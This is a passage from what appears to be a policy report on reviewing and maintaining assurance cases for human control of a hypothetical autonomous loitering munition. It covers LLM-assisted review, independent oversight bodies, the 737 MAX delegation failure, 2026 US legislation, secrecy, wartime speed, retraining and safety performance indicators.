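| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Giving the models steps to follow clearly helped, while adding an example made little difference. But the averages don't show that some reviews looked better than they were. When criticising the argument, the last step of the review, models given both steps and an example scored well for informativeness (1.1 to 1.3) but worse for usefulness (3.0 to 3.55). A busy official could easily mistake such a detailed review for a good one.

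The models did best at spotting structural errors. The pump's safety case used five labels twice, and in one review GPT-4.1 found all five. But the models often missed some of the duplicates or overlooked unsupported claims. They sometimes referred to parts of a case that didn't exist. Gemini reported that two claims with the same label both lacked evidence, when one of them had plenty. The models also objected to documents that the researchers couldn't show them.

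The models also scored the cases, nearly always in the middle of the scale. Their agreement on individual scores was about what chance would produce, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

All four models are far weaker than the best ones at the end of 2026, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study's design also has weaknesses that a better model wouldn't fix. There was no agreed list of the real errors in the cases, so the share of them that any model found is unknown. One person did the ratings, after agreeing guidelines with a colleague. The cases were public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

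An armed force could run a more useful test by planting errors in its own cases, as it might to test human reviewers. Some should be easy to find, such as a duplicated label. Others should resemble the flaw in the munition's attention claim, where every sentence is reasonable but one about noticing the picture is missing. A model that catches only the easy errors can still save people days of work on 400 documents, provided that they don't assume the rest is sound. The armed force should also find out which model helped to write the case, because the same model may well overlook the same things when it reviews it.

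## Who can review a weapon when there is no regulator

A second team of reviewers can find errors that the first team missed, but the ministry that wants the weapon usually chooses that team, pays it and acts on its findings. The ministry can still get an honest review if it gives up some control over the reviewers.

### What makes a reviewer independent

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Reviewers are technically independent if they had no part in developing the system and form their own view of the problem, preferably with their own tools. They are managerially independent if their boss is outside the development programme and they decide for themselves what to examine. They are financially independent if someone outside the programme controls their budget.

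A reviewer of the hypothetical loitering munition could have some kinds of independence and lack others. A team from another company may have its own managers and money, but if it borrows the manufacturer's simulator, which ignores the effect of ridges on the radio link, it will repeat the manufacturer's mistake. A team with its own simulator could find the mistake, but if it works for the programme manager, the manager might have it spend the year checking maintenance logs instead. If the programme pays for the review month by month, it might stop paying soon after the first bad result.

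The standard is about finding faults, so a reviewer who has to help decide whether to field a weapon needs more than it offers:

- **Access to evidence** means seeing the raw trial records and talking to operators, as well as reading the finished case.
- **Power to stop approval** means that the weapon can't enter service over the reviewer's objection, or at least that somebody senior has to overrule the reviewer in writing.
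- **Freedom to report** means that the reviewer can tell people outside the programme what they found without losing their job or their next contract.

A reviewer's independence can conflict with their access to information. An engineer who works beside the designers learns about problems that are never documented, but may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues. An outsider can be blunt, but may see only what programme staff choose to send. Independent reviewers can also be careless. The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case approved it without reading the reports.

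### The 737 MAX and delegated review

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so American law allows it to delegate design checks to some of the manufacturer's employees, whom the manufacturer still pays. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

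Boeing changed the aircraft's automatic trim system during development, making it more powerful and extending it to low speeds. Some FAA officials who needed to know about these changes did not. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about 4 seconds. The House transportation committee's final report, published in 2020, found that Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of the 10-second result and did not tell the FAA.

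These employees had excellent technical knowledge, good access to the evidence and the power to refuse to approve a design. But the company that wanted the aircraft approved also managed them and paid their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the certificate but lacked the information that might have led it to do so.

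Congress tightened the FAA's delegation system in 2020. The FAA now has to approve the people who act on its behalf, and it can fine a company whose managers interfere with them. Delegation continues because the FAA still can't employ enough specialists to replace it. An armed force will have the same difficulty with a new weapon, since the engineers who best understand the software probably work for the firm that wrote it.

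The regulators were still useful after the second crash, on 10 March 2019. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, European regulators followed on 12 March, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March for 20 months. Even if one regulator trusted the manufacturer too much, others could look at the same accident and decide for themselves, whereas no foreign official can ground a munition.

### The Pentagon's senior review

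Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), lists three approvers for each stage. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before use.

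The early approval is valuable because a designer can still add a camera or a longer warning before the dive. The officials are also senior enough to stop a programme. But they rely on material that the programme and their own staff prepare, and they want the armed forces to have new weapons. The under secretary for research and engineering also oversees the writing of testable requirements for these weapons, and so helps both to set the requirements and to judge whether the weapons meet them.

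Reviewers may also never ask whether the operator can stop a dive, the question that matters most for the munition. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that the directive requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" people will use the weapon. It doesn't require manual human control. Officials could reasonably approve the munition without asking that question, because its commander chooses the area, the time limit and the types of radar.

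The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an "urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, though a classified annex can hold the details. An armed force can fire most of a small stock of munitions in 30 days, so Congress may learn of a waiver too late to influence how most of them are used.

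Basumallik and colleagues also point out that a waiver can outlast its expected duration without a new notice, and that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports that Congress receives. They suggest requiring an update whenever the Pentagon extends a waiver, and regular updates on any waiver with no end date. This would take very little work, because the officials who extend a waiver already know their reasons.

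The public knows very little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Pentagon officials had said little about which weapons had gone through it or with what outcomes. Congress then required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. If the reports include rejections, congressional committees will be able to see whether the review ever stops a weapon. If it has never rejected or changed one, it would be reasonable to ask whether every weapon submitted was good enough to pass unchanged.

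### Lawyers, safety boards and testers

The government lawyers who carry out the legal weapons review usually work outside the development programme, and an adverse opinion can end the programme. But they need engineers to tell them how the weapon behaves, and they seldom publish their conclusions. A favourable opinion also doesn't show that an operator controls the weapon, because a weapon can be lawful without a stop function, for example if its commander uses it only against radars in an empty desert.

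The American military services have boards that review the safety of munitions. The navy set up its board after a fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal killed 134 sailors in 1967. Its members understand explosives and software, and weapons programmes take their objections seriously. They would want to know where a munition comes down if an operator stops an attack while the warhead is live, but they do not usually assess whether the operator could see an ambulance in time to stop the attack.

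The Pentagon's operational test office comes closest to an independent reviewer of the whole weapon. Congress created it in 1983 because it doubted what the services were reporting about their own weapons. The director reports directly to the defence secretary, can see any test record in the department and has to approve the test plans of major programmes. Those programmes can't go into full production until the director has reported on the results to the secretary and Congress. But the director can't forbid a weapon's use, and the services run most of the tests. A cheap munition's programme might also be too small to come under the office's oversight.

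In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to be cut from 94 staff to 46 and its contractor support to end. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office still has its legal powers, but it can send fewer people to trials and will have to accept more of what the services tell it. Financial independence is meant to prevent this weakness, but here the department under review proposed the budget cut.

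Congress has also ordered a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the team has until January 2028 to assess the major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. If only 200 operators use the munition, its recognition model might not count as major, although it would be more dangerous than an office chatbot with 50,000 users.

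### Britain's reviewers

Britain has a body with more of a regulator's powers. The Defence Safety Authority, formed in 2015, grew partly out of the reforms that followed the Nimrod inquiry. It is part of the defence ministry but outside the chain of command, and its director general's authority comes directly from the defence secretary. It can order a unit to stop an unsafe activity, and it publishes an annual report. If its remit covered control as well as accidents, it would be a natural choice to review the munition's assurance case. It would then need staff who understand operators and targeting, and ministers willing to let it delay a weapon for reasons other than safety.

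British defence projects also use independent safety auditors, who come from outside the design team, read the safety case and report on whether it meets the standard. The project or the manufacturer often chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to work for them again, so the auditor has little independence beyond the technical kind. The ministry could cheaply make auditors more independent by assigning them from a central list and paying them from a central budget.

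Since November 2024, the ministry has had a separate policy for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each major part of the ministry and requires more senior approval for riskier uses. As with the American senior review, the people who approve a risk belong to the organisation that wants the system. Naming them is still useful, because an officer whose name is on the approval has a personal reason to ask about the 12 late commands left out of the radio trial.

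| Reviewer | Who they answer to | Can they stop the weapon? | Can they report outside the ministry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senior review | The defence secretary | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | Congress gets annual reports and notices of waivers |
| Legal weapons review | Senior government lawyers | Usually, if they find the weapon unlawful | Seldom |
| US munitions safety boards | Their own service | They can object, but a senior official can accept the risk | Seldom |
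| US operational test office | The defence secretary | They can delay full production of major weapons, but not forbid use | Yes, to Congress |
| UK Defence Safety Authority | The defence secretary | Yes, on safety grounds | Yes, in an annual report |
| UK independent safety auditor | Often the project that pays | No | Only if the contract allows it |

Everyone in the table works for the defence ministry or under a contract connected with it. None of them has both the job of deciding whether operators can control a weapon and the power to keep it out of service if they can't. An armed force could combine their work, for example by giving the test office's results to the officials who approve the weapon and requiring a written answer to each criticism. That would be an improvement, though the defence secretary could still overrule all of them.

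### The American bills of 2026

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are policy, so an administration can rewrite them. In memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. Basumallik and colleagues report that the aims include keeping up with AI capabilities and adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, or what a new directive would change.

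Three days after the memorandum, U.S. senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would put much of the directive into law, and a later administration could not remove a law by memorandum. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, has also argued for statutory guardrails in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

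The bill sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment". A weapon is at level 1 if its failure to act as designed would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Despite their name, the levels are defined by how dangerous a malfunction would be, with no mention of what a person has to decide. The munition would be at level 2 because it carries a warhead. But if it hits a permitted radar with an ambulance beside it, it has acted as designed, so the level doesn't reflect the kind of accident that a control case mostly addresses.

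Under the Coons-Reed bill, before anyone starts a prototype or formal development, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify that the weapon's design lets people exercise appropriate judgement and keeps the weapon within the intended time and area, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the under secretary would verify the weapon again in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. By then the programme must have demonstrated that the interface, training and procedures let people exercise that judgement. This requirement is helpful because an assurance case with no evidence about human judgement couldn't satisfy it.

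The directive requires three officials to approve a weapon at each stage, and the bill would require only one. The Pentagon could keep the other two as a matter of policy. If it didn't, the under secretary for policy, the approver least involved in developing and buying weapons, would no longer have a say.

A verification would last three years. The Pentagon would also have to review any older weapon that it had approved or exempted under the directive and that lacked a valid verification. If the weapon were already in service, officials would have to review it as if it weren't. This is a strong rule, because people tend to assume that a weapon is safe once armed forces have used it for years, as they did with the Nimrod. But a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would count as verified too. If the munition's manufacturer replaced the stored list of radars with a learned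 model, it could call the result a variant because the airframe, warhead and radio were the same, even though everything the reviewers had learned about target recognition would be out of date.

#### What the Senate committee changed

The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. The text is section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), reproduced on the website Bill Sponsor. Some of the committee's changes strengthen review and others weaken it.

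| Subject | Coons-Reed bill | Senate committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight as a general policy | "continuous and rigorous" | "appropriate" |
| Who verifies the weapon | The under secretary for research and engineering | The same, or anyone the defence secretary designates |
| Updated legal review before fielding | The under secretary can waive it temporarily in a conflict | No such waiver |
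| Weapons without continuous monitoring | Exempt if the defence secretary finds them safer than supervised ones and no defence committee in Congress objects within 30 days | No such exemption |

The right to choose a designee could matter a great deal, because the defence secretary could designate either an independent expert or the head of the service that is buying the weapon.

Dropping the last exemption in the table closes one way for weapons to avoid the whole section. It also removes the only power that either version gave anyone outside the Pentagon to block anything. Under the Coons-Reed bill, a single congressional committee could have stopped an exemption by objecting, though courts might have struck down that power because the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983.

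The committee added a list of features that weapons should have, including operator supervision, a way to intervene at every stage and a fallback to manual control under jamming. The whole list applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those three items only "when appropriate given system design". This is looser than the Arms Control Association's description, which says systems "must" have them. A designer who leaves out the radio link to save weight could then argue that a stop command isn't appropriate for that design. A stricter text would require a radio on any munition that needed a stop command.

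Other additions would help reviewers directly. Weapons should record how they selected targets and what their operators did, so that people can check an attack afterwards. Operators could report an unreliable weapon or a poor interface "without fear of reprisal". The Pentagon would also keep a central collection of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation's. If several units reported that pictures arrived late, a reviewer could learn of the problem before it led to the death of an ambulance crew.

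Both versions would expand the operational test office's job by requiring its director to ensure that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. This would apply whatever the size of the programme, so cheap munitions would no longer be exempt. The Coons-Reed bill sets 12 testing requirements for every weapon it covers. The committee kept all 12 for level 2 but would apply them at level 1 only where relevant, and would let the director designate someone else to do the job. The office had just lost half its staff, so it would still find this difficult.

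#### Would the munition be covered?

Both versions exempt operator-supervised weapons from review before fielding if they target equipment, such as missiles, to intercept sudden or massed attacks. Much air defence would probably qualify, including the Patriot, which killed three allied airmen in 2003. Nobody can hold a long review of each interception, but this review takes place before the weapon is fielded, so the need for quick decisions in battle doesn't explain the exemption.

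The munition isn't an interceptor, but two other passages in the committee's version might exempt it. The first exempts a weapon that guides itself to a target a person individually designated, provided that it doesn't choose among potential targets. This wouldn't cover the munition, which does choose. The second, in the definition of an autonomous weapon, excludes a weapon that would count as autonomous only because it guides itself to a "target class" that an operator designated before launch.

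The commander designates a class, "any radar of these types", before launch, so the manufacturer's lawyers could argue that the munition isn't an autonomous weapon. A reviewer could answer that the munition also searches for 30 minutes and picks one radar from several, which is more than guiding itself in the last seconds. The reviewer seems to have the better argument, but such a typical example shouldn't be open to dispute. Changing "target class" to "individual target" in the definition would settle the dispute.

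The committee's version ends with an instruction that nothing in the section should be read as preventing the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based military capabilities in a crisis, conflict or war. An official in a hurry might treat this as an exemption, though it isn't quite one. The directive's waiver at least requires a senior official to approve it and Congress to be notified. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee left the waiver out of its text, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

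The House took a lighter approach in its own draft, which Basumallik and colleagues describe. The draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. For the munition, this would mean recording the commander's and operator's names for each launch. These records would help an investigator afterwards, but they wouldn't give the operator more time.

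The House passed its version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 22 July. One section covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of the office's annual reports. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The rules in section 1647 were the Senate committee's proposal from June. Negotiators could change or drop any of them, so readers should check the enacted text before relying on them as law.

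### Geneva and outside inspection

In November 2026, the UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. "Instrument" can mean a binding protocol or a political declaration, and states haven't decided which they want. The talks may run until 2028, so a weapon that enters development now could be in service before states agree on a text.

The main proposals so far don't include outside inspection. The UN group's December 2025 draft left testing and review to each state, and the American verification provisions, in the Coons-Reed bill and section 1647, keep the decision inside the Pentagon.

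States have accepted inspection of other weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit declared sites, and a member state can request a surprise inspection of another member, though none ever has. Control over autonomous weapons is harder to inspect. A chemist can test a sample for nerve agent, but examining a munition doesn't show whether its operator will watch one munition or three at once. The owner could also change the software after the inspectors leave.

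Inspectors could still watch a trial with ordinary operators, or read the records of past attacks. This would give other states some evidence they now lack about how an armed force operates. But the force would have to reveal how its operators make decisions, and few armed forces would currently agree to that.

### Substitutes for a regulator

Where there is no regulator, an armed force or a parliament could ask several other kinds of people to review a control case. These reviewers have different strengths, so it matters which job each is given.

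#### Outsiders with security clearances

Outsiders can examine secret military work, as they do in the nuclear weapons industry. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at the sites where the United States builds and dismantles warheads. The board is separate from the department that runs the sites, and its staff have security clearances and can enter them. It can't shut a site, but it can publish recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. Britain's civil nuclear regulator has more power. It licenses the sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield, where Britain makes its warheads, and can stop work there, although it doesn't judge the warheads' design.

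A similar board for autonomous weapons could have its own budget from the legislature and the right to see raw trial records. If the board objected to the munition, the defence secretary could still approve it, but would have to explain why in writing to the legislature. This seems the most promising substitute, because it has most of the independence of a regulator and leaves the final decision about the war with an elected government. Finding members would be difficult, because many of the people who understand these weapons work for the firms that make them, and someone who plans to return to such a firm in two years isn't financially independent.

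#### Allies

Allies have a strong interest in preventing errors that could kill their own forces. Two of the airmen killed by Patriots in 2003 were British, so Britain had good reason to ask how American crews identified aircraft. An ally that plans to buy an autonomous weapon, or to fight beside it, could ask to see the assurance case and repeat some trials with its own operators. The ally's reviewers would have their own managers and funding, and many would already have security clearances.

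Allies are probably better at reviewing a weapon's risk to friendly forces, which they share, than its risk to civilians, which they may not. They can refuse to buy the weapon, but they can't stop its owner from using it. A small country that depends on a large one for its defence may also not want to report many faults in the large country's weapon.

#### Legislatures

A legislature is the only substitute for a regulator that can stop funding the weapon. It also represents the public, though not the people who live near the targets. But most legislators lack both the time and the training to read an assurance case, so they rely on auditors such as the Government Accountability Office, which found the weaknesses in the testing of Aegis, and on notices and reports from the ministry they are supposed to oversee.

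Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes one critic, Tsotniashvili, who thinks putting the directive into law is necessary but not enough. He warns that without ways to hold people to account, the provision may preserve only "the appearance of human control". A committee could make its oversight less of a formality by asking a few specific questions about each weapon, such as how many attacks ordinary operators stopped in trials, who paid the reviewers, and which doubts officials accepted. The questions would fit on one page, and the committee would learn something even from a vague answer.

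#### Advisers inside the firms

An armed force could also require the manufacturer to employ advisers on law and human control who work with the designers. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. If an adviser is present when the designers choose the munition's starting height, the operator can gain another 5 seconds at almost no cost. Two years later, a reviewer may be able to object to the height but not change it.

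This, however, is close to Boeing's arrangement. The advisers would have excellent access and early influence, but the firm would manage and pay them. They could improve the weapon, and their notes would help later reviewers. But counting their approval as independent review would repeat the FAA's mistake.

#### Resident evaluators

Two AI companies made arrangements for outside review in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations publish independently,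 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators like these could sit in a weapons programme, attend trials and read the hazard log as it grows. They would see the 412 radio commands before anyone reduced them to 400. They would be more independent than Boeing's employees because they work for another organisation. But unlike bank examiners, they have no regulator behind them that can penalise the company they review. They can publish a warning, but the company can release its model anyway or decline to renew the agreement. For a weapon, much of the warning would be secret, so the agreement would have to name somebody outside the programme who must receive it in full.

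The resident evaluators and the board of cleared outsiders would work well together. The evaluators would collect evidence from the first design meeting onward, and the board would judge the finished case and report to the legislature. The board should choose and pay the evaluators, because otherwise the programme could end the arrangement when it became uncomfortable.

### Secrecy

An armed force has good reasons to keep parts of a control case secret. If an enemy learned that operators need 8 seconds to judge a picture and can handle only one munition each, it could switch on three radars at once. The list of radars that the munition recognises would be even more useful to the enemy, which could change its radars' signals to avoid a match.

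Classifying an assurance case can protect the weapon, but it also reduces the number of people who can find mistakes in the case, and the people who classify it are often the ones whom the mistakes would embarrass. The armed force should therefore treat the parts of the case separately. It could keep the reaction times, radar types and radio frequencies secret while publishing details that would not help an enemy: who reviewed the weapon, who chose and paid the reviewers, how long they spent, whether they saw the raw records, and whether anybody overruled them.

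Readers can use the published part to judge how seriously to take the government's statement that the munition is under control, but not to determine whether the statement is true. A statement that two cleared teams spent four months on the case and that the minister overruled one objection gives them more to judge by than a statement that the weapon "passed all required reviews", although both could describe the same weapon.

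### Speed in war

The strongest practical argument against outside review is that it takes time, and people may die while they wait for the weapon. Hegseth took this position in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, writing that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik et al.).

Whether that is true for a particular weapon depends on numbers that the memo's general rule leaves out. Suppose the munition would save two friendly soldiers a week by destroying air defences, and a review delays it by 10 weeks. Then 20 soldiers die because of the delay. Suppose also that a serious fault in the stop function would kill 80 people over the war, and that the review has a 75 percent chance of finding such a fault. If the chance of a fault is *p*, the review saves 0.75 × 80 × *p* = 60*p* lives on average. This exceeds the 20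 lives lost to the delay if *p* is above 20/60, or about 33 percent.

If reviewers work alongside the programme from the start, the final review might add only 2 weeks. That delay would lead to 4 deaths, so the review would be worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault were above 4/60, or about 7 percent. That doesn't seem high for a new weapon with new software and hurried trials. The calculation gives soldiers' and civilians' lives equal weight and leaves out the law, which doesn't let a commander trade one for the other so simply. Still, it shows that a late review would lead to many more deaths from delay than an early one, so the concern about speed is partly a reason to start the review sooner.

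In a real emergency, an armed force could also approve the weapon for only part of its operating envelope. It might allow immediate use over open sea or empty country, with one operator per munition, while trials near settlements continue. The approval would expire after 60 days unless reviewers had seen the first results and the official who signed it signed again. This is less convenient for a commander than a general waiver, but the weapon reaches the front nearly as quickly. If the operators turn out to need 14 seconds, the armed force learns this before it uses the munition in a town.

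## Keeping the case valid after changes and in use

Reviewers approve one version of a weapon, with certain operators, inside one operating envelope. For the invented loitering munition, the approval covers particular software and operators who have passed the standard course and control one munition each. Two years later, the approval may still be on file when none of these conditions is still met.

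Some changes are deliberate, such as retraining the model that recognises radars or adding a new type of target. The enemy makes others, for example by putting decoy transmitters beside a clinic. New crews may arrive after a shortened course, or a commander who is short of people may give each operator three munitions. In the last two cases, the munition, including its software, is identical to the one the reviewers saw.

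Under Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023), a variant can fall outside an earlier senior approval if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. Shorter training and more munitions per operator aren't on the list. The directive separately requires a monitoring regime for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". "Use" could cover both, but the directive doesn't require senior officials to review the weapon again after such a change. An assurance case for control therefore needs its own list of changes that end the approval, with staffing near the top. An expiry date, like the three years in the American bills, would come too late if shift patterns changed soon after approval.

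### What to do when something changes

The template for later changes by Bloomfield and colleagues covers an impact assessment, new tests, and an update to the case that somebody has to approve. For a control case, the work could go like this:

1. Describe the change, including effects that nobody intended. A retrained model may be larger, for instance, and take processor time from other software.
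2. Find every claim, side claim and assumption that depends on what changed, and follow the links up to the top claim.
3. Sort the evidence for those claims into evidence that still applies, evidence that doesn't, and evidence that nobody is sure about.
4. Repeat the tests behind the last two groups.
5. Send the case back to the independent reviewers if the change is on a list agreed beforehand.
6. Give the new version to a few units first, and keep a record of which unit has which version.

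Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a similar sorting of claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, with an estimate of the cost of renewing the evidence for each claim. They cite a survey which found that engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand, at high cost and with many errors, and tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects. Such overestimates are harmful because a programme will soon stop reporting small changes if each one reopens the whole case.

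The list in step 5 should include new target types, a wider operating envelope, a shorter course, more munitions per operator, and any change to the display or the stop function. It should also include any change after which a control claim fails its test. Someone outside the programme should settle arguments about whether a change is on the list, because people in the programme will nearly always think it isn't.

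### A retrained target recogniser

Suppose reviewers approved a version of the munition with a learned model for recognising radars. The enemy then alters its radar signals, and the engineers retrain the model on last month's recordings. They compare the old and new models on 1,000 new recordings, 900 of military radars and 100 of civilian ones. The old model classifies 810 military and 99 civilian recordings correctly, 909 in total. The new model classifies 882 military and 94 civilian recordings correctly, 976 in total.

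The new model misclassifies six in 100 civilian radars as military, compared with one in 100 for the old model, even though the overall score has risen from 90.9 to 97.6 percent. If the munition passes as many civilian radars as before, its operators will have to stop about six times as many attacks on them.

The rest of the case fares unevenly:

| Part of the case | Does the old evidence still apply? | What the team does |
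|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | No | Tests the new model on recordings kept out of training, and counts civilian radars and decoys separately |
| Search area and time limit | Yes, if separate software enforces them | Confirms that nobody has changed that software |
| Radio claim | Yes | Nothing, since the radios and the terrain are the same |
| Turning claim | Unsure | Measures whether the new model slows the flight software, and repeats the dives if it does |
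| Picture claim | Unsure | Measures again how accurately the munition locates radars |
| Attention claim | No | Repeats the trial with operators, using the new model's reports |

The turning claim is in doubt because one of its side claims, that the trial munitions flew with the same software as armed ones, is no longer true. If the recogniser has its own processor, the engineers can reword the side claim and keep the 30 dives as evidence. The picture claim is in doubt because the new model may report fainter radars, which the receiver locates less accurately. If the error grows from 80 metres to 120, the camera has to cover 170 metres in every direction instead of 130, which makes an ambulance look smaller on the screen.

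Retraining a radar model can affect the operator's attention because the model determines which pictures the operator sees. The old model's mistakes might have been pictures of empty fields, which anybody would reject, while the new model's mistakes might show a real radar beside a runway, which is harder to reject. The new model may also send more reports, closer together.

So the judgement branch, which had the weakest evidence to begin with, needs most of the new work. A programme in a hurry is likely to rerun the software tests instead, because they take little effort. The directive might not prevent this. It requires tests after a change to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", and allows for further tests of any new or revised operating state. A retrained munition still circles, reports and dives as before, so an official could reasonably say that it has no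 new operating state.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss a gradual decline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this kind of comparison in its pattern for systems that keep changing. If each update may lower the share of wrong attacks that operators stop by up to one percentage point, ten updates could reduce it from 96% to 86% without failing any single comparison. The team should also test every version against the original pass mark of 95%.

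### Who knew what, and when

A munition that works destroys its own records. Whatever an investigator will need has to leave by radio before impact or come from the operator's console, and jamming will leave gaps. For each attack, the armed force should keep:

- the commander's limits, any roads or buildings the commander excluded, and the picture of the area that the commander looked at before launch;
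- the munition's software version, the signal it matched, and the times at which it reported, dived and received commands;
- everything on the operator's screen, with the time it appeared, and every button press;
- how many munitions the operator was watching, how long they had been on duty, and whether anybody had switched off the rule that ends a dive when the link fails.

Suppose a munition hits a radar with an ambulance beside it, and the operator pressed the stop button at second 11, one second too late. The display log shows that the picture arrived at second 5, so the operator decided in the 6 seconds that the time budget allows. The fault was in the link, and retraining the operator would not have fixed it. A log of button presses alone would have made the operator look slow.

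Even a full log records only what was on the screen. On the Vincennes, the data were right, but the crew believed otherwise. Soon after every attack that went wrong, and after a random sample of the others, supervisors should therefore ask operators what they saw. A copy of the records should leave the unit within a day so that the people under investigation don't hold the only copy.

### Warning signs and when to stop

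UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles whose current edition was published in March 2023 (UL, 2023), uses safety performance indicators to detect when a safety case has gone wrong. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each indicator belongs to a particular claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Lagging indicators count events such as accidents, while leading indicators count things that tend to come before them. Lagging indicators alone don't satisfy the standard.

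For example, if one in 200 of the munition's attacks has a listed reason to stop, and operators miss 5 in 100 of those, an attack will wrongly go ahead about once in 4,000 attacks. A record of 200 attacks without such a miss would provide almost no reassurance, because operators who miss half of the attacks they should stop would still have a clean record about 61 percent of the time.

A miss is much more informative. Operators who just meet the pass mark would have at least one miss in their first 200 attacks about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent for operators who miss half. One confirmed miss that early is therefore a good reason to suspend use until somebody has read the logs. But the unit will only find out about a miss if someone reviews the recorded images of attacks that went ahead.

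Leading indicators give an earlier warning. They could include pictures that arrive after second 2, reports less than 6 seconds apart, and mistakes on the console's practice pictures. Suppose a unit's operators see 100 practice pictures of ambulances a week, and the armed force suspends the unit if they miss 10 or more. Operators who miss 5 percent on average would reach 10 by chance in about 3 percent of weeks, while those who miss 15 percent would reach it in about 94 percent. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but suspend more good units. The armed force should set the threshold before deployment, when no commander is pressing for the munitions to be returned.

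For some signs, the threshold should be a single occurrence. For example, if an operator is watching two munitions, the unit is already outside the envelope, and no statistics are needed to show it.

Suspension can be partial. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses for vehicles that range from driving more slowly, through limits on where they may go, to grounding the fleet. An armed force could restrict one unit to unpopulated areas, go back to the previous software, or withdraw a version everywhere. Planners need to work out these fallbacks in advance, because losing the munition in the middle of an operation could get aircrew killed. Suspension should also be automatic, and continued use should require the signature of a named officer outside the unit, so that the decision does not fall to the person who most wants to keep firing.

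A claim can also be false while all its indicators look fine, and nobody can attach an indicator to every claim in a large case. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves by counting losses that came without warning. The standard is meant for products that work "without human intervention", according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, so an armed force would have to write its own indicators about operators.

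Aviation also uses voluntary reports to find problems that nobody thought to measure. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. The FAA set up a confidential reporting system soon after the crash. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within 10 days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

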